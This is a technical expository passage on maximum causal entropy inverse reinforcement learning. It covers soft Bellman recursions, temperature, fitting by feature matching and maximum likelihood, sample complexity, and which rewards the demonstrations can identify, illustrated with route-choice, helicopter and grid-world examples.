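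Mai and colleagues let the weight on entropy vary from state to state. If the weight at the fork is w, the choice there adds w ln 2 to the fork's soft value, and the shared road has probability 2ʷ/(2ʷ + 1). This is 2/3 when w is 1 and approaches 1/2 as w approaches zero. They infer the weights along with the reward, using features such as how much the routes through a state overlap. On taxi data and on a grid world, their model recovered the demonstrated trajectories better than the standard one.

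### Where the problem is convex

The recursion solves the problem for one θ. The whole problem, which includes matching the totals, could have misleading local solutions if it is not convex. Gleave and Toyer warn that it is not convex in general. Their warning applies to the step-by-step policy, and an example with just two consecutive choices can show why.

A driver joins the ring road with probability p and, once on it, takes the first exit with probability q. The demonstrator uses that exit on a quarter of trips, so a policy that matches the demonstrator must have pq = 1/4. Two such policies are p = 1/4, q = 1 and p = 1, q = 1/4. Their average is p = q = 5/8, which uses the exit on 39 per cent of trips. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions that meet the constraints must also meet them, so this problem is not convex in p and q.

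Visitation frequencies can describe the same behaviour. Let x be the share of trips that join the ring road and y the share that take the exit. The constraint is then y = 1/4. The two policies have x = 1/4 and x = 1, and the average of their frequencies, x = 5/8 and y = 1/4, still satisfies the constraint. Under this average, a driver on the ring road takes the exit with probability y/x = 0.4.

The same change of variables works in general. Let dₜ(s, a) be the probability of being in state s at step t and taking action a. The feature totals are linear in these frequencies. So is the requirement that traffic into a state equals traffic out of it:

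Σₐ dₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) dₜ(s, a)

The causal entropy, −Σ γᵗ dₜ(s, a) log[ dₜ(s, a) / Σ_b dₜ(s, b) ], is concave in the state-action frequencies dₜ(s, a), and dividing each frequency by its state's total at that step recovers the policy. The problem is also convex in the products of probabilities used in the 2010 proof, but there is one product for every possible history, so their number grows exponentially with the horizon. Using frequencies requires only one number per state, action and step.

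Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL In Mean-field Games And GNEP Framework*, state that the problem is non-convex in policies but convex in visitation frequencies. Their setting is a game in which each agent responds to the overall behaviour of a very large population. For a single demonstrator, convexity means that a policy satisfying the recursion and matching the totals is the global solution.

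### Ordinary values and temperature

Ordinary value iteration uses the same backward pass with a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. The two are close when one action is much better than the rest. With |A| actions available,

maxₐ Q(s, a) ≤ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) ≤ maxₐ Q(s, a) + ln |A|

The extra term reaches its upper limit when all the actions are equally good. Over time it can add up to as much as ln |A| / (1 − γ), which is about 110 for three actions and a discount of 0.99. Adding the same amount to every state's value would not change the policy, but the gain is larger where many good options lie ahead, so a soft-optimal driver tends to prefer junctions with many exits to long roads with no turnings.

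How strongly the driver leans depends on the scale of the reward. Let a number α multiply the entropy term. The equations become

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/α ) and π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

By analogy with physics, α is called the *temperature*. As it approaches zero, the policy settles on the best action, provided there are no ties. As it grows without limit, the policy approaches a uniform choice among actions. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c. If two routes differ in return by 1, the policy takes the better one 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Multiplying the rewards by five raises this to 99.3 per cent, while dividing the original rewards by ten lowers it to 52.5 per cent.

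Doubling every reward changes the soft policy, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it leaves the best policy unchanged. Maximum causal entropy IRL normally fixes the temperature at 1, so the size of the weights also reflects how consistent the demonstrator is. If a driver takes the better of two roads nine times in ten, the inferred difference in return is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. For a driver who takes it six times in ten, the difference is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.4. The first driver may care more about the difference or may just make fewer mistakes, so it is risky to compare the raw size of two people's fitted weights.

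### Infinite horizons

An infinite horizon has no last step from which to start the backward pass, so the soft values have to solve the equations for V and Q all at once, with the same values at every step. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the method to discounted problems of this kind and called the resulting policies soft Bellman policies. Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018), in a paper with the same title, also treated the long-run average of causal entropy and showed that both versions have convex reformulations.

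Discounting guarantees a solution because it makes the recursion a contraction, which brings any two guesses closer together. Kang proves this by comparing two tables of Q-values that differ by at most Δ in any entry. The sums of their exponentials differ by a factor of at most e^Δ, so the soft values differ by at most Δ. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and the discount shrinks it to at most γΔ. Repeated sweeps therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point. At a discount of 0.99, cutting the worst-case error by a factor of 1,000 takes 688 sweeps.

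Without discounting, there may be no answer at all, even when every reward is negative. Ziebart and colleagues noted this in 2008, and a single junction is enough to show it. The driver can leave for the destination, with reward 0, or drive around either of two blocks and return to the same junction, with reward r each time. Let Z be the partition function, the sum of exponentiated returns over all trips from the junction. A trip either leaves at once, which contributes 1, or goes around one of the blocks and begins again:

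Z = 1 + 2eʳ Z, and hence Z = 1 / (1 − 2eʳ)

There are 2ⁿ trips with n laps, and each has weight eⁿʳ. The sum of the weights over all trips, Z, is finite only if 2eʳ is less than 1, so r must be below −ln 2 ≈ −0.69. The probability of leaving is 1/Z.

| Reward per lap | Probability of leaving | Expected laps |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26% | 2.8 |
| −0.7 | 0.7% | 145 |
| −0.6 | no solution | no solution |

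At −0.6, the entropy gained by choosing between the two blocks is larger than the penalty for the lap, so the driver can always do better by staying longer. An ordinary optimal driver would leave immediately in all three cases. A discount of 0.9 restores a solution at −0.6, with a soft value of about 2.16 and a 12 per cent chance of leaving each time.

This problem does not affect the final fit if every demonstration ends. If the demonstrator averages n laps, matching that average requires 2eʳ = n/(n + 1), which is always below 1, so the sum converges. Ziebart and colleagues state more generally that the entropy-maximising weights give a finite partition function when every demonstration reaches its destination in finitely many steps. A search for those weights can still try values for which the sum diverges.

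When the objective is the long-run average reward, the recursion in its standard form is no longer a strict contraction, and adding a constant to every value in a solution gives another solution. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues recover a contraction in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) by assuming that the process keeps mixing between states under any policy, and by changing the transition probabilities used in the recursion.

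### Linear dynamics and quadratic rewards

Continuous actions turn the sum in the log-sum-exp into an integral, which usually has no formula. Ziebart and colleagues found an exception in 2010. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic, every soft Q-value has the form

Q(s, a) = aᵀMa + 2aᵀNs + terms that do not involve a

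Here s and a are vectors, and M and N are matrices that the backward pass computes, with M negative definite so that extreme actions have low value. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian curve, so the policy is a normal distribution with mean −M⁻¹Ns and covariance −½M⁻¹. The mean is the action that an ordinary optimal controller would take. The soft value is again quadratic, so the same calculation applies at the previous time step.

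One experiment used a simulated helicopter and five 100-step demonstrations of imperfect hovering. The reward from maximum margin planning led to a poor controller. The optimal controller for the maximum causal entropy reward did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost, and often better. The soft policy matches the demonstrator's expected cost, and the optimal controller is the same policy without its random variation, which can only add to the expected cost when the cost is quadratic.

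### The same equations from hidden preferences

The economists' model of hidden reasons leads to the same recursion as well as the same choice probabilities. John Rust developed this dynamic discrete choice model in 1987 by extending Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of decisions. The driver takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the private component, or shock.

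Kang shows why the two models agree when the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale. The probability that such a shock is below x is exp(−e^−(x + c)), where c ≈ 0.577. The best option is below x only if every option is, so the probabilities multiply:

P( maxₐ [Q(s, a) + ε(a)] ≤ x ) = exp( −e^−(x + c) · Σₐ exp Q(s, a) )

The value of the best option follows another Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), so its expected value is the soft value, V(s). A similar calculation gives each action a probability of exp(Q − V). The driver can't foresee tomorrow's shocks and so values the next state at V, which leads to the same recursion. With a discount factor of zero, future values drop out, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* identifies the result as McFadden's original model. Economics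 also has a proof that stationary optimal policies exist, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) credits to Rust in 1988.

The entropy bonus is the average benefit from the shocks. A driver picks an unattractive road only on days when its shock is large, and the average shock on those days is −log π(a | s). For a road chosen one day in ten, this is about 2.3. Averaging −log π(a | s) over all the driver's choices gives the entropy.

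According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it is unclear from an economic standpoint why people should care about the entropy of their own policy. The paper describes another possible origin for the softmax rule, from Matějka and McKay (2015), in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information about the options. That account covers a single choice, and a version for sequences of choices would also have to track how the person's beliefs change.

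The interpretation matters when someone uses the reward to give advice. Suppose a driver takes road A on 60 per cent of days and road B on the rest, and a planner proposes always taking A. The data and the fitted reward are the same whether the driver chooses B by mistake or for private reasons. If the choices of B are mistakes, always taking A raises the driver's expected reward by 0.4 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.16. If they reflect private reasons, the driver can no longer act on those reasons, and average welfare falls by −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

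Hidden shocks also explain the disagreement about the three routes. The ln 2 at the fork is the benefit the driver expects from seeing two new shocks there and choosing the better road. This benefit is realistic if the roads differ in ways that matter on the day, such as traffic. If the roads separate only for the last few metres, the driver has almost nothing to learn at the fork, and assuming independent shocks of the usual size overstates the value of the shared road.

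## Fitting the reward to demonstrations

For any weights, the soft recursion gives the best policy. To fit a reward, a program searches for the weights whose policy has the same feature totals as the demonstrator. It guesses the weights, compares the two sets of totals, corrects the weights and repeats until the totals agree.

### One round of the algorithm

The program first adds up the features along each demonstrated trip and averages the totals over all trips. The result, μ_D, stays fixed. Each round then has three steps, which Ziebart and colleagues set out in 2010.

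1. *Backward pass.* Starting from the last step, compute the soft values for the current weights θ, and from them the policy πₜ(a | s).
2. *Forward pass.* Starting from the distribution of starting states, p₀, compute the visitation frequencies:

   d₀(s, a) = p₀(s) · π₀(a | s)

   dₜ₊₁(s′, a′) = πₜ₊₁(a′ | s′) · Σₛ,ₐ p(s′ | s, a) dₜ(s, a)

   The model's feature totals are μ(π_θ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ dₜ(s, a) φ(s, a).
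3. *Update.* Move the weights along the difference between the totals, with step size η:

   θ ← θ + η ( μ_D − μ(π_θ) )

The passes run in opposite directions because the value of a turn depends on the roads after it, while the chance of reaching a junction depends on the roads before it. The update raises the weight on motorway miles if the demonstrators drive more of them than the model predicts, and lowers it if they drive fewer. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses a step size of λ/t, where t increases by one each round. Starting t at the suggested value of 1,000 halves the step size over the first 1,000 rounds.

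The program can only match behaviour that the states can represent. In an example from Heim, ships from the east and the west pass through the same channel on their way to a port. After the channel, ships from the east always turn north-east and ships from the west always turn north-west. If the state records only a ship's position, the fitted policy gives each direction a probability of one half, wherever the ship came from. Adding the ship's origin to the state fixes this but increases the number of states.

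Heim also writes that the learned policy should choose uniformly among actions in states that no demonstration visits. This holds only if nothing learned elsewhere affects the choice. When junctions share features, a penalty for hard left turns, learned from demonstrations in the city centre, also applies at a junction that no driver reached.

### The same fit as maximum likelihood

A statistician could arrive at this algorithm without mentioning entropy, by looking for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Under the soft policy, the log-probability of an action is Q − V, so the actions of one trip contribute

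Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ ] − Vₜ(sₜ) )

with no future value at the last step. The likelihood of a trip also includes the probabilities of the dynamics' outcomes, but these don't depend on θ. When the demonstrator's trips follow the assumed dynamics, averaging over them makes the expected value of the next state cancel the value subtracted one step later. Only the value of the starting state is left:

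L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E[ V₀(s₀) ] + constant

The log-likelihood is therefore the demonstrator's expected return minus the soft value of the start state, which is the highest expected return plus entropy that any policy could achieve under the same reward. Multiplying every reward by a large number would raise both terms, so L(θ) improves only when the reward favours the recorded trips over the alternatives.

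Gleave and Toyer show that the algorithm's update is the gradient of L. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average of its terms' derivatives, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. Applying this rule at each step from the start gives the model's expected feature totals as the derivative of V₀, so the gradient is μ_D − μ(π_θ). With a discount below 1, L is the usual log-likelihood with less weight on later choices. At γ = 0.9, the twentieth choice has 14 per cent of the weight of the first.

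The soft value of the start state is the maximum of θ · μ(π) + H(π) over all policies π, where H(π) is the causal entropy. This expression is linear in θ for each policy, so its maximum over policies is convex in θ. L is therefore concave, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes cannot get stuck at a local maximum. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved that maximum likelihood is the exact dual of maximising causal entropy for discounted, infinite-horizon problems with linear rewards.

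### Fitting three routes by hand

The three-route network is small enough that its reward can be fitted with a calculator. Routes 1 and 2 share their first road, and route 3 is separate. Suppose the demonstrators take route 3 on 80 per cent of trips. The reward has a single feature, which marks route 3 and has weight θ. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting.

The fork has a soft value of ln 2, so the start has a soft value of log(2 + e^θ). The model's probability for route 3, which is also its expected feature total, is

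P(route 3) = e^θ / (2 + e^θ)

The gradient is 0.8 minus this probability. With a step size of 1, the fit goes as follows.

| Round | Weight θ | Predicted share of route 3 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.333 | 0.467 |
| After 1 | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.356 |
| After 2 | 0.823 | 0.532 | 0.268 |
| After 10 | 1.846 | 0.760 | 0.040 |
| Limit | 2.079 | 0.800 | 0 |

The solution is e^θ = 8, or θ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The log-likelihood per trip, 0.8θ − log(2 + e^θ), rises from −1.10 at θ = 0 to −0.64 at the solution. The zero reward could explain any behaviour when the demonstrator was assumed to be perfectly optimal, but here it fits worse than the solution. The final policy has a causal entropy of 0.64, the negative of its log-likelihood per trip, as the duality requires.

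### How the noise model changes the answer

The estimate θ = 2.08 depends on how the analyst assumes drivers choose. Under a softmax over ordinary Q-values, the fork adds no value, so the probability of route 3 is e^θ / (1 + e^θ) and the same data give θ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the shared road divides into ten variants instead of two, e^θ / 10 must equal 4 under the soft model, so θ = ln 40 ≈ 3.69.

| Assumption | Inferred weight | Predicted share of route 3 if only one alternative stays open |
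|---|---|---|
| Softmax over ordinary Q-values | ln 4 = 1.39 | 80% |
| Soft policy, two variants of the shared road | ln 8 = 2.08 | 89% |
| Soft policy, ten variants of the shared road | ln 40 = 3.69 | 98% |

All three reproduce the 80 per cent exactly, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right. Their predictions differ once a closure leaves only one alternative to route 3. An analyst who draws the map in finer detail will infer a stronger preference from the same trips, even if the drivers regard the ten variants as one road.

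*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward in the soft model that fits it. If the demonstrators don't choose actions the way the soft model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may differ from theirs.

The fitted weight also depends on the assumed temperature. Halving the temperature in the three-route fit halves the weight to 1.04, which is harmless with a single group of drivers. Assuming one temperature for drivers who differ in consistency is a bigger problem, because it makes the less consistent drivers' preferences look weaker than they are.

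*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves a worst-case result for estimators that fit a shared reward after the analyst has fixed each demonstrator's temperature. For any error level below the maximum, it constructs a finite dataset on which every such estimator has at least that much error. The result doesn't establish how often real data resemble these datasets.

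### Pittsburgh taxis

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues believed their taxi study was the largest application of IRL so far. The GPS traces covered 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. The researchers split them wherever a cab stopped for long enough, which gave about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the remainder. Each destination required its own decision process, but all shared one set of weights.

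The model's predicted routes matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance driven than the fastest routes did, and most of this gain came from learning road preferences at all. When the researchers instead fitted the weights with a softmax over ordinary Q-values and predicted the route with the highest total reward, the gain shrank by only about one point. The choice of noise model can greatly change the inferred weights but have little effect on which route is best.

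Applications have since become much larger. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a Google Maps route model, published in 2024, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and the survey calls it the largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem.

### A simulated helicopter

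In their 2010 helicopter study, Ziebart and colleagues tested whether the method could learn from imperfect demonstrations of hovering, which they made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. The features were quadratic, so a policy that matched the demonstrator's feature totals was guaranteed to match its expected cost under any quadratic cost function.

According to the researchers, maximum margin planning failed on these data because no cost function has an optimal trajectory with the demonstrated features. Maximum causal entropy succeeded because it could match the features with a stochastic policy. The conditions suited the method, since the dynamics were known and the true cost had the form the model assumed. The study is evidence that the method is robust to noisy actions, but it does not show how well the method works when the dynamics are wrong or features are missing.

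### Rewards from neural networks

Choosing features by hand is laborious, and a neural network can compute the reward directly from the state and action. The likelihood still makes sense, and so does its gradient, with the derivative of the reward in place of the features:

∇L(θ) = E_D[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

But L is no longer guaranteed to be concave. Suppose the reward for route 3 in the three-route network is the product of two weights, w₁w₂, as in a neural network with two layers of one unit each. The gradient for w₁ is w₂ times the gap between 0.8 and the predicted share, and the gradient for w₂ is w₁ times the same gap. If both weights start at zero, both gradients are zero and the predicted share stays at one third. A fit that starts from random weights would almost certainly not get stuck at this point, but larger neural networks have no general guarantee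 of reaching the best fit.

Zeng and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for non-linear rewards. Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy once and updating the reward once. If the reward changes smoothly with its parameters and the process mixes well, the average squared size of the gradient over K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The fit therefore approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best solution. If the reward is linear, every such point is a global solution.

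The feature-matching guarantee also no longer holds when the reward is a neural network. Where the gradient is zero, the learner and the demonstrator have equal expected totals of ∇r_θ. But the components of ∇r_θ depend on the fitted network, and the true reward may not be a linear combination of them, so equal totals no longer imply equal returns under the true reward. Gleave and Toyer say that the method still appears to work well in practice.

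### Luck in the recorded outcomes

The equivalence between likelihood and feature matching holds when the recorded outcomes occur at their true rates, but in a small sample they usually don't. The driver in the earlier example chose the risky shortcut on four trips out of ten and got through on three of those four, although the shortcut floods half the time. Suppose the only reward is a weight c for getting through dry.

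To match the raw average of 0.3 successful shortcuts per trip, a policy must take the shortcut on 60 per cent of trips, which requires c/2 = ln 1.5, or c ≈ 0.81. The maximum likelihood estimate depends only on the driver's choices. The driver took the shortcut on 40 per cent of trips, which gives c ≈ −0.81. When the raw average is matched, one lucky trip is enough to make the driver appear to prefer the shortcut rather than dislike it.

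Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum likelihood and matching the raw totals agree on finite data when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the objectives differ by the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′)] along the recorded trips, which measures how much better the outcomes were than expected. This sum is a difference of convex functions and need not be convex itself, so the maximum likelihood objective can lose its concavity even with a linear reward, while matching the raw totals remains a convex problem.

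In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues had already noted that the log-likelihood is non-convex in this case. They suggested first fitting the model to the raw totals, then running the resulting policy in the known dynamics to get better totals, and then fitting the model again to those.

### How many demonstrations the fit needs

In the three-route network, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 2.5/√n after n trips, or 0.25 after 100 trips. The prediction error shrinks faster than the error in the weight because the log-likelihood is flat at its maximum. The expected extra log-loss per trip from not knowing θ exactly is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 trips.

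Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended this to matching feature totals in general, with any finite number of linear weights and possibly infinite sets of states and actions. Once n is large enough, the extra log-loss falls in proportion to 1/n. So does the squared error in the weights, if the error in each direction is scaled by how strongly that direction affects the fit. Earlier analyses had guaranteed only 1/√n for the loss, a rate at which a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. The result doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state. It also holds when no reward in the class explains the demonstrator exactly, in which case the errors are measured relative to the best reward in the class.

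If the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, the expected extra loss from fitting d weights to n demonstrations is about d/(2n). The taxi study had 22 weights and roughly 1,850 training trips, which would give an extra loss of 0.006, compared with a total log-loss of 6.85 per trip. More trips would therefore have helped little, while better features or a better choice model might have helped more. The Google Maps model has more parameters than trips, so this formula can't be used to show that its extra loss is similarly small.

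Matching raw totals is less efficient when outcomes are random. In the shortcut example, if the driver's true rate is 40 per cent, matching the raw number of successes takes about 2.7 times as many trips as maximum likelihood to estimate c equally well. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random dynamics can be both statistically optimal and computationally practical.

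Inferring a reward does not necessarily require fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning. With deterministic dynamics, cloning attains the same d/n rate if a policy with d parameters describes the demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that IRL is preferable when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, and cloning in the opposite case.

When the dynamics are unknown, fitting the reward also requires samples from the environment. In *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) assume a simulator that can generate the next state for any state and action. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, and on the order of 1/ε⁴ to guarantee a policy within ε of the demonstrator's.

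### Fitting the policy first

If the reward can be any function of state and action, one maximum-likelihood solution requires no planning: r(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is the demonstrator's policy. With this reward, every soft value is zero and the soft policy equals the demonstrator's. In the three-route network with an even split at the fork, route 3 has a return of ln 0.8 and each other route has a return of ln 0.1, so the difference is again ln 8.

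Behavioural cloning can estimate these log-probabilities, but many other rewards imply the same policy, so a second step has to select one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the analyst choose the rule for selecting the reward, for example that doing nothing always earns zero. A classifier estimates the policy, and standard regression methods then compute the reward that satisfies the rule. The paper bounds the final error with separate terms for the two stages.

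*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) selects the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. This is an orthogonal projection, which cannot increase distances, so the second step doesn't amplify errors in the log-probabilities from the first. The data are N consecutive steps of one long trajectory. Neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the useful sample size is closer to N divided by the mixing time, the number of steps until the state is nearly independent of the starting state.

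For a family of policies with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error of the reward falls roughly as 1/N, apart from the error of the family itself. When Belomestny and colleagues assume only that the soft Q-values vary smoothly with the state, the rate is

squared error ∝ N^(−2β/(2β + k))

up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of state variables and β measures smoothness. They also proved a lower bound with the same exponent, so no estimator can improve on this dependence on N without further assumptions. With β = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for two state variables and a million times as much for twenty.

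That calculation assumes known dynamics and known visitation frequencies for the demonstrator. Belomestny and colleagues also give an algorithm that estimates what it needs from the recorded trajectory, but this approximation adds further error terms. In both cases the error is the distance to the smallest compatible reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's actual reward.

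## Which rewards the demonstrations can and cannot single out

Even with unlimited demonstrations and exact computation, a soft-optimal policy leaves one number in the reward undetermined for every state. If the reward in the Pittsburgh taxi model could be any function of road segment and turn, more than 300,000 numbers would be undetermined. Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the road network stays the same, but it can produce badly wrong predictions when a road closes.

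### The set of rewards that fit

Under the soft model, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An analyst who knows the policy and the dynamics knows everything on the right-hand side except V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that the policy does not restrict V. For any function v of the state, substituting v for V in the formula gives exactly one reward with soft-optimal policy π and soft value v.

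The converse takes one line to check. Under the new reward, the immediate reward plus the discounted expected v of the next state equals log π(a | s) + v(s), so

log Σₐ exp( log π(a | s) + v(s) ) = v(s) + log Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s)

The function v therefore solves the soft value equations, which have only one solution when the discount is below 1. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent ones because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves n numbers free, which matches the n values of v. Belomestny and colleagues prove the same characterisation for continuous states.

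Setting v = 0 gives the reward log π, under which the demonstrator never needs to look ahead. If a driver puts up with an ugly road because it leads to the beach, then under this reward the driver likes the road itself.

A perfectly optimal demonstrator would reveal even less. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the reward changes that keep the same actions optimal: the analyst can choose any new value function and can also lower the reward of each inferior action by any amount. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes inferior actions at rates that show how inferior they are, which rules out the second kind of change. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) characterise the remaining ambiguity for all the behavioural models common in the field.

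### Potential shaping

Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by u(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) u(s′), where u is the difference between their state functions. This is potential shaping, averaged over next states. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed shaping in 1999 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Given a potential Φ, a number for each state, the shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

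Each state's potential is added once on arrival and subtracted once on departure. With an infinite horizon, or a potential of zero at the end of the trip, the extra terms add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the driver does. Gleave and Toyer show that the soft policy doesn't change, because Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s) and their difference stays the same.

Switching from one reward that fits the demonstrations to another shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so these rewards all rank policies in the same order as long as the dynamics stay the same. A planner that only has to drive in the original road network can use any of them.

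The choice of reward matters when the network changes. Suppose road A leads from a junction to village X and road B leads to village Y, and a single road continues from each village to the destination. Road B costs the driver 1 more than road A, and there is no discounting. The driver takes road A 73 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a second reward matches the true one, except that it charges a toll of 3 on road A and refunds it at village X.

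| | True reward | Toll and refund |
|---|---|---|
| Road A | 0 | −3 |
| Leaving village X | 0 | +3 |
| Road B | −1 | −1 |
| Share taking road A, original map | 73% | 73% |
| Share taking road A after a diversion to village Y | 73% | 12% |

On the original map, everyone who pays the toll also collects the refund, so no number of trips can distinguish the two rewards. After a diversion sends road A to village Y, drivers who take it would pay the toll but miss the refund, so the prediction falls from 73 per cent to 12, although the drivers' preferences have not changed.

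The error comes from attaching the toll to the road. If the toll were charged on arrival at village X instead, it would disappear along with the refund, and the prediction would stay at 73 per cent. Shaping the reward this way leaves the policy unchanged under any dynamics. But road A always leads to X on the original map, so the data cannot show whether a charge belongs to the road or to the village.

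Random outcomes add a similar ambiguity. In the flooded-shortcut example, getting through earned 1 and a flood earned −100, each with probability one half. A reward of −49.5 for taking the shortcut, however it ends, produces the same behaviour. If a new drain reduces the risk of flooding to 1 in 1,000, drivers would take the shortcut 69 per cent of the time under the original reward and practically never under the flat one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of change to the reward S′-redistribution and proves that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by redistribution, shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

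In his 1976 critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to old decisions can fail under a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to look for the specific reward behind the demonstrations, not just one that fits them.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward depends on where the demonstrator is and not on the action. Write the identity for two actions, a and b, in the same state and subtract. The terms r(s) and V(s) drop out:

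log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = γ ( E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b] )

When each turn always leads to the same place, we can calculate the difference in soft value between two places from how often drivers turn towards each. If 73 per cent turn towards X and 27 per cent towards Y, and the discount is 0.9, then V(X) exceeds V(Y) by about 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

Two states are *linked* if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If X is linked to Y and Y to W, the two differences add up to the difference between X and W. The dynamics are *decomposable* if chains of links connect every pair of states. The choices then determine all the soft values up to one constant, and the identity gives the reward up to a constant too. Adversarial IRL, a later method that trains a classifier to infer rewards, relies on the dynamics being decomposable.

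Gleave and Toyer give two examples that fail this condition. In the first, the only moves are from state A to state B and back. No state can move to both, so they aren't linked. The second is a grid coloured like a checkerboard, where every move goes to a neighbouring square. White squares lead only to black squares and black squares only to white, so no chain of links joins the two colours.

Suppose the discount is 0.9, and we add 9 to the reward of every white square and subtract 10 from every black one. A robot that starts on white gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 on its next step, and this repeats for as long as it moves. Whichever route it takes, the changes add 0 to its total if it starts on white and −10 if it starts on black, so its behaviour can't reveal them. Letting the robot stay where it is would link all the squares. It could then gain 9 on every step by standing on white,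 for a discounted total of 90, so the changes would affect its behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, satisfy the condition. The condition is also not enough under random dynamics. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. Every pair of states is linked, but the demonstrator has no influence on where it goes, so it chooses actions uniformly, just as it would if all the rewards were equal. Cao and colleagues show that decomposability is necessary and sufficient if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states. Actions are independent if no action's outcome probabilities are a weighted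 combination of the others'.

The state-only assumption also excludes some plausible rewards. For example, the taxi study included a feature for hard left turns, which describes a move between two roads. But the data can contradict the assumption, because with more than two actions there are usually more equations than unknown soft values, and most policies don't satisfy them all. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the soft values by least squares, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

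### A known number of steps

A deadline also narrows the set of possible rewards, even if the reward depends on actions. Suppose the reward stays the same over time and the demonstrator knows how many moves remain. On the last move there is no future to consider, so the choice probabilities give the exact differences in reward between the actions in each state. With two moves left, the probabilities also depend on how good the next states are with one move left, so they provide a comparison between states that the last move alone cannot.

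Kim and colleagues worked out when demonstrations are enough to identify the reward. For deterministic dynamics and a single starting state, the log-probability of a trip is its return minus a constant, so unlimited data determine the return of every possible trip up to that constant. Dividing these returns among individual steps requires solving a linear system with one equation for each trip and one unknown for each state-action pair. Even many trips can still give too few independent equations to determine the reward at each step.

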